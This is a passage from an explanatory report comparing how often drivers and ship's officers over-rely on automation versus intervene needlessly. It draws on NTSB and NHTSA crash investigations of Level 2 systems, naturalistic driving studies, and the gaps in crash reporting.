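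Some of those decisions don't need calibrated trust either. Benk and Sokol point out that people can also deal with uncertainty by adopting a rule in advance, instead of relying on a machine's judgement. The signs that told Chinese drivers to switch off driver assistance before roadworks gave them such a rule. A driver who follows it doesn't have to judge the car's ability while approaching a closed lane.

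Another option is to have people drive while the automation keeps watch, which a machine can do for hours without getting bored. De Winter worked on a simulator study at Delft with 91 participants, in which some supervised automation while others drove by hand with automation as a backup. The backup took over if an eye tracker found the driver distracted. The researchers kept false alarms low so that drivers wouldn't come to distrust it, and didn't announce when it was active so that they wouldn't rely on it. The backup would still have to handle whatever the driver missed. In San Antonio, the driver missed a stopped car at night while travelling at 74 mph, and Ford's sensors were not built to recognise a stopped car in those conditions.

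## Which failure is more common: crash records, usage data and their gaps

Experiments can show how to make people trust automation more or less, but not whether drivers and ship's officers more often rely on it too much or intervene too much. Regulators need to know this before they act, because stricter driver monitoring does much more good if most drivers watch the road too little than if their main fault is taking over needlessly.

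The two failures can be compared by how often they happen, how much harm they do each time, and how much harm they do in total. These comparisons can give different answers. Suppose drivers make 10,000 unneeded takeovers for every intervention they miss, but a missed intervention does 100,000 times as much harm on average. Missed interventions then do ten times as much harm in total, even though they are far less common.

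The answers also depend on whether one counts behaviour or its results. A driver who reads a phone for ten seconds on an empty motorway is over-reliant but hasn't missed an intervention, because the car didn't need one.

### What the NTSB found in its earlier crashes

The NTSB found that inattention or distraction stemming from over-reliance was part of the probable cause of every partial-automation crash it investigated before the two BlueCruise crashes. *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, by NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, lists four of these crashes. The earliest, in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, was the first fatal crash of this kind in the United States. The others happened in Culver City and Mountain View, California, in 2018 and in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

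With San Antonio and Philadelphia, that makes six crashes out of six. But the NTSB chooses which road crashes to investigate and tends to choose serious ones that raise questions about the technology, so these six can't show what share of all crashes involve over-reliance.

The evidence for over-reliance was also stronger in some crashes than in others. In Mountain View, the driver was playing a game on his phone. In the other earlier cases, the NTSB inferred that drivers had stopped paying attention from their failure to respond to obvious hazards that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. The inference is reasonable, but a driver daydreaming for reasons unrelated to the automation would leave much the same record.

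### How NHTSA sorted 956 Tesla crashes

NHTSA has examined far more crashes. Its investigation EA22-002 covered Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in about two million cars. Autopilot combines cruise control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to the end of August 2023 in which someone had at first alleged that Autopilot was on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows:

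| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Tesla was using a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated to it | 81 | 7 |
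| Other | 37 | 0 |

The investigators based their conclusions on the first three types, 467 crashes in all. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, an attentive driver would have had time to avoid each of the 211 frontal crashes or make it less severe.

The investigators had enough data to measure this time in 109 of the frontal crashes:

| How long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes |
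|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In July 2023, for instance, a Tesla in Warrenton, Virginia, drove at highway speed into the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. The Xiaomi driver in Anhui, by contrast, had a little over two seconds after the warning.

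The investigators could establish the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of them the driver braked in the last second or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered in the last second or not at all. These drivers had also met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention. This is the best evidence that missed interventions are a regular pattern in Level 2 crashes and not peculiar to the few that the NTSB chose.

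This pattern still comes from one company's cars. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver with permissive automation that was easy to switch on. Autopilot also resisted drivers' attempts to steer and switched Autosteer off if they persisted. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed on their own. Tesla's design therefore gave drivers a reason not to make small corrections.

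Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to improve the warnings. When NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

### When a driver switches off the steering by accident

The 111 crashes that followed an accidental override are poor evidence that drivers intervene too much, because these drivers apparently didn't mean to take over. They turned the wheel hard enough to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on and maintained the car's speed. The car then drifted out of its lane with nobody steering. In 43 of the 55 cases that the investigators studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

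The Tesla drivers thought Autosteer was steering when nobody was. This is mode confusion, as on the *Manawanui*, where the crew made the opposite mistake and thought they were steering when the autopilot was. NHTSA considers inattention, together with Tesla's design, the main contributor. A driver watching the road would probably have noticed the drift, so over-reliance explains these crashes better than excessive caution.

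Over-reliance took a different form in the crashes on slippery roads, where drivers left Autopilot on in conditions for which Tesla didn't recommend it. Once a car lost its grip, it usually left its lane almost at once, so even an alert driver might not have prevented the crash.

The frontal crashes also did more harm than the crashes after an accidental override. About one in 16 of the frontal crashes was fatal, but none of the 111 override crashes was. If both types had been equally deadly, the chance of seeing no fatal crash among the 111 would be less than one in 1,000. Among the crashes studied in detail, 49 people were injured in 143 frontal crashes, and one person was injured in 55 override crashes. A car that hits a stationary lorry at full speed does more damage than one that drifts into a barrier. But these figures cover only crashes, and most takeovers don't end in one.

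### How often drivers take over

*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) analysed recordings of 16 men on their everyday trips, eight in Cadillacs with Super Cruise and eight in Teslas with Autopilot. The men took control from the automation 739 times in 678 hours of driving, or a little more than once an hour. The true rate per hour of automated driving must be higher, because the 678 hours include time when the automation was off, and the study counted only takeovers with at least ten seconds of automation before them and ten seconds of manual driving after.

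Most of these takeovers were uneventful. The car made only small movements in the ten seconds after 67% of the Super Cruise takeovers and 62% of the Autopilot ones. Strong braking followed about a quarter of takeovers. Fewer than one in 20 led to what Yang and colleagues class as an evasive manoeuvre. Those manoeuvres happened mostly in slow traffic, at average speeds of 12 mph for the Cadillacs and 18 mph for the Teslas.

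In about four cases out of ten, the car reached a slip road or a smaller road within a minute of the takeover. Many of these drivers were probably leaving the motorway, so their takeovers don't show whether they distrusted the automation and should not be counted as excessive.

A smooth takeover may still have been necessary. A driver who brakes gently well before reaching a queue of stopped cars may have prevented a serious crash. Yang and colleagues didn't replay the takeovers in simulation, as Waymo does, so their figures give only an upper limit on how often these 16 drivers intervened needlessly.

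Drivers start takeovers far more often than cars request them. Yang and colleagues cite interviews in which some Tesla owners said they took over because the car braked harshly or stayed behind a slow vehicle. Others thought the automation was unsuited to a bend, a hill or a merging lane, and some were short of time. A few couldn't say why they took over. An impatient driver who takes over to overtake a lorry doesn't need to intervene for safety, but more trust in the automation wouldn't have prevented the takeover.

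A study of 47 cars by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, found that drivers mostly overrode the automation by braking or accelerating and rarely by steering. The Level 2 features were on for about a third of the average trip (7.2 of 22.8 minutes).

### Does leaving the automation off do any harm?

Drivers in the Virginia Tech study left the automation off for two-thirds of a trip, but the study can't show how much of this was disuse, or neglect of a useful tool. Most of the use was on motorways, where the features are designed to work, and much of the time with the automation off was probably on roads that didn't suit it.

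Some disuse is sensible. Homendy often uses the adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but avoids its lane-centring because, she says, "I will get distracted". She loses some convenience but stays busy with the steering, and she probably loses little or no safety, since Cicchino found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation.

Homendy cites IIHS research in which rear-end crashes fell by 50% in cars that had both automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. A driver who turns these off after a few false alarms loses that protection, and if they later run into the car in front, the crash will probably be recorded as ordinary inattention. Disuse could therefore do considerable harm that nobody traces back to it. The harm depends on which feature drivers turn off, and the studies of takeovers don't cover emergency braking.

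### Evidence that many drivers do pay attention

The largest of the older studies gives a much more favourable picture of Level 2 drivers than the crash investigations do. In *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent cars for four weeks each to 120 drivers, who drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both steering and speed automated. Drivers did other things at the wheel, but no more with the automation on than off, and they responded to the car's prompts to intervene.

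The study recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. None involved a request to take over, and Russell and colleagues found no statistical link between how much automation was on and how often these events happened.

This is good evidence that over-reliance isn't universal, but the study was far too small to measure the rate of serious crashes. If over-reliance caused one serious crash in every million automated miles, the chance of even one in 70,384 miles would be only about 7%. The drivers also knew cameras were recording them and had only four weeks to get used to the car.

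An experiment by the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, also goes against the usual account. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* found that drivers had a higher mental workload with Level 2 automation than without it, as measured by a task in which they responded to signals while driving. The researchers suggest that drivers may have been paying more attention to the road when using the automation. However, the participants were new to the technology, which may have added to their workload.

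Differences in drivers' experience may explain much of the conflict with the studies in which drivers looked away more. Homendy describes a 2024 study by the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which drivers learned the sequence of their cars' attention warnings over time and did other things between them. If careful beginners often become complacent as they gain experience, a study of beginners will underestimate over-reliance. The cars in Russell and colleagues' study were also early models that may have needed more help, which would have kept drivers busier.

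### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system, as he told police. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

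The street has a 30 mph limit and ends at a junction where drivers must turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

These findings support Tesla's claim that the driver's action caused the crash, as The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* points out. They don't explain why he pressed the accelerator. He might have mistaken it for the brake, fallen ill or pressed it deliberately, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*.

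If the preliminary findings are confirmed, this was a faulty intervention, because the harm came from what the driver did after overriding the software. The intervention was probably also unneeded, though nobody has shown what the car would have done at the junction by itself. The crash is poor evidence that drivers are too cautious, since an over-cautious driver would brake.

The crash shows that a takeover can be as deadly as a failure to take over. But pressing the accelerator is one of the most common ways to override a Level 2 system, and it is nearly always harmless. Drivers do it to join a faster lane or to speed up a car that hesitates at a junction. One fatal crash doesn't show how dangerous the average override is, just as the San Antonio crash doesn't show how dangerous the average glance at a screen is.

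### Harmless cases disappear

Investigators start from crashes, so they rarely see a mistake that did no harm. An invented example shows how badly this can distort a comparison:

| | Missed interventions | Unneeded takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that end in a crash | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Crashes for investigators to study | 50 | 10 |

Unneeded takeovers were 10,000 times as common as missed interventions, but someone who had only the crash reports would conclude that missed interventions were five times as common. The crash reports would still be a fair guide to which failure did more total harm if the crashes were equally severe and investigators heard about all of them.

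Crash records also leave out harmless over-reliance. In the study by Mueller and colleagues, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first warning for letting go about every three minutes. The drivers recorded by Yang and colleagues took over about once an hour. The two studies used different cars and methods, and someone who lets go of the wheel may still be watching the road. But drivers may well lapse at least as often as they take over, and nearly all of these lapses also end without a crash. Comparing every needless takeover with only the fatal lapses would therefore be unfair.

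### What manufacturers report, and what they don't

Since July 2021, manufacturers have had to report serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash qualifies if, for example, someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle has to be towed away. The 30-second window should also capture crashes that happen just after a driver takes over.

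By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. The next highest count was 99, and nine manufacturers had reported fewer than 10 each. The NTSB doubts that Tesla's drivers crash often enough to explain such a large gap, since more than half of new cars from other major manufacturers can also combine automated steering and speed control.

A likelier reason is that Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, while other companies often depend on customers to tell them, which can make those companies look safer. Ford's cars didn't transmit whether an airbag had inflated. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks late, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month late, when the NTSB asked about it. The NTSB concludes that crashes with Level 2 systems are probably under-reported.

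Tesla doesn't hear about every crash either. It mostly receives data when an airbag or a similar device goes off, according to NHTSA, and airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that American police record. A damaged aerial or a poor mobile signal can also stop the car from sending anything.

Even a complete list of crashes wouldn't be enough to calculate a crash rate, because manufacturers don't have to report how many miles their cars drive with the automation on. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require this in 2017, and closed the request in 2026 after judging NHTSA's response unacceptable. Without the mileage, nobody outside the companies can tell whether 2,439 crash reports reflect dangerous automation, heavy use or good reporting.

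The published reports also leave out many details that would help to classify the crashes. In October 2025, two Teslas stopped on motorways in Arizona and Florida, and other vehicles hit them. Two people died. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says that Tesla blacked out the description of each crash and the software version as confidential. The cars might have braked for obstacles that weren't there, in which case an alert driver could have pressed the accelerator. Or the cars might have stopped because the drivers had fallen asleep or become ill and didn't respond.

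In May 2026, a Model 3 crashed at 104 mph in Clute, Texas, killing its driver. Investigators have published what the driver did with the accelerator in the Katy crash, but key details of the Clute crash are redacted, so the public can't tell whether the driver or the software sped the car up. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes, NHTSA filings show* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths known from similarly redacted records. NHTSA is investigating how Tesla reports its crashes.

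Detailed investigations could settle such cases but are rare. NHTSA has opened 46 special investigations of Tesla crashes in the past decade, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026).

### Robotaxis and ships

California collected yearly counts of takeovers in cars with test drivers until 2026. DEKRA's *Many Causes for Disengagement from Highly Automated Driving* describes an analysis in which takeovers started by the car became rarer between 2014 and 2019 as companies gained experience. Waymo's simulations suggest that for every takeover that prevented contact, at least 1,000 did not.

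Robotaxi companies with remote helpers publish much less. All seven that Senator Markey asked refused to say how often their helpers intervene, so the public mostly knows about cases where something went wrong. In some of those cases the cars sent too many requests for help, and in others a helper gave a wrong answer or drove badly.

At sea, there are few autonomous voyages to count, and accident reviews of crewed ships don't sort collisions and groundings by whether the officers relied too much on the autopilot. To compare the two failures, researchers would need to know how often officers take the helm on uneventful voyages and how often they stop keeping watch without anything going wrong.

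### Which failure matters more in each setting

Unneeded interventions are almost certainly more common than missed ones among test drivers, and probably among owners of Level 2 cars as well. Drivers take over about once an hour, and if the automation needed intervention that often, inattentive drivers would crash very often. It is much less clear whether *excessive* interventions are common, because most takeovers do almost no harm and many are not prompted by doubt about the automation.

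A missed intervention does far more harm than a needless one, and in Level 2 cars missed interventions probably also do more harm in total. The frontal crashes in EA22-002 killed 14 people, and no comparable set of deaths from needless caution has been found. Investigators could have overlooked some, but a crash within 30 seconds of a driver taking over should appear in the same federal reports. The harm from disuse is harder to rule out, especially if drivers switch off emergency braking.

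That conclusion doesn't carry over to robotaxis, where a needless request can leave a car blocking an ambulance, or to ships supervised from shore, where the only direct comparison is a simulator study of seven officers.

| Setting | What people count | Denominator | Which failure the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 cars, crashes | Reported crashes with the automation on shortly before | None, because manufacturers don't publish comparable mileage | Over-reliance does more harm |
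| Level 2 cars, everyday trips | Takeovers, glances and warnings | Hours or miles driven, in small samples | Unneeded takeovers outnumber missed interventions, but lapses of attention may be just as frequent |
| Cars with test drivers | Disengagements and simulated contacts | Test miles | Unneeded takeovers are far more common, though usually harmless |
| Robotaxis with remote helpers | Known incidents | None, because companies withhold the number of requests and interventions | Neither; the known cases include excessive requests and faulty interventions |
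| Crewed ships on autopilot | Accidents that investigators examine | None, because nobody publishes hours on autopilot | Over-reliance, but only from a few selected accidents |
| Autonomous ships supervised by a person | Officers' decisions in a simulator | 56 encounters, half of which needed a person | Neither; missed and unneeded interventions were equally common |
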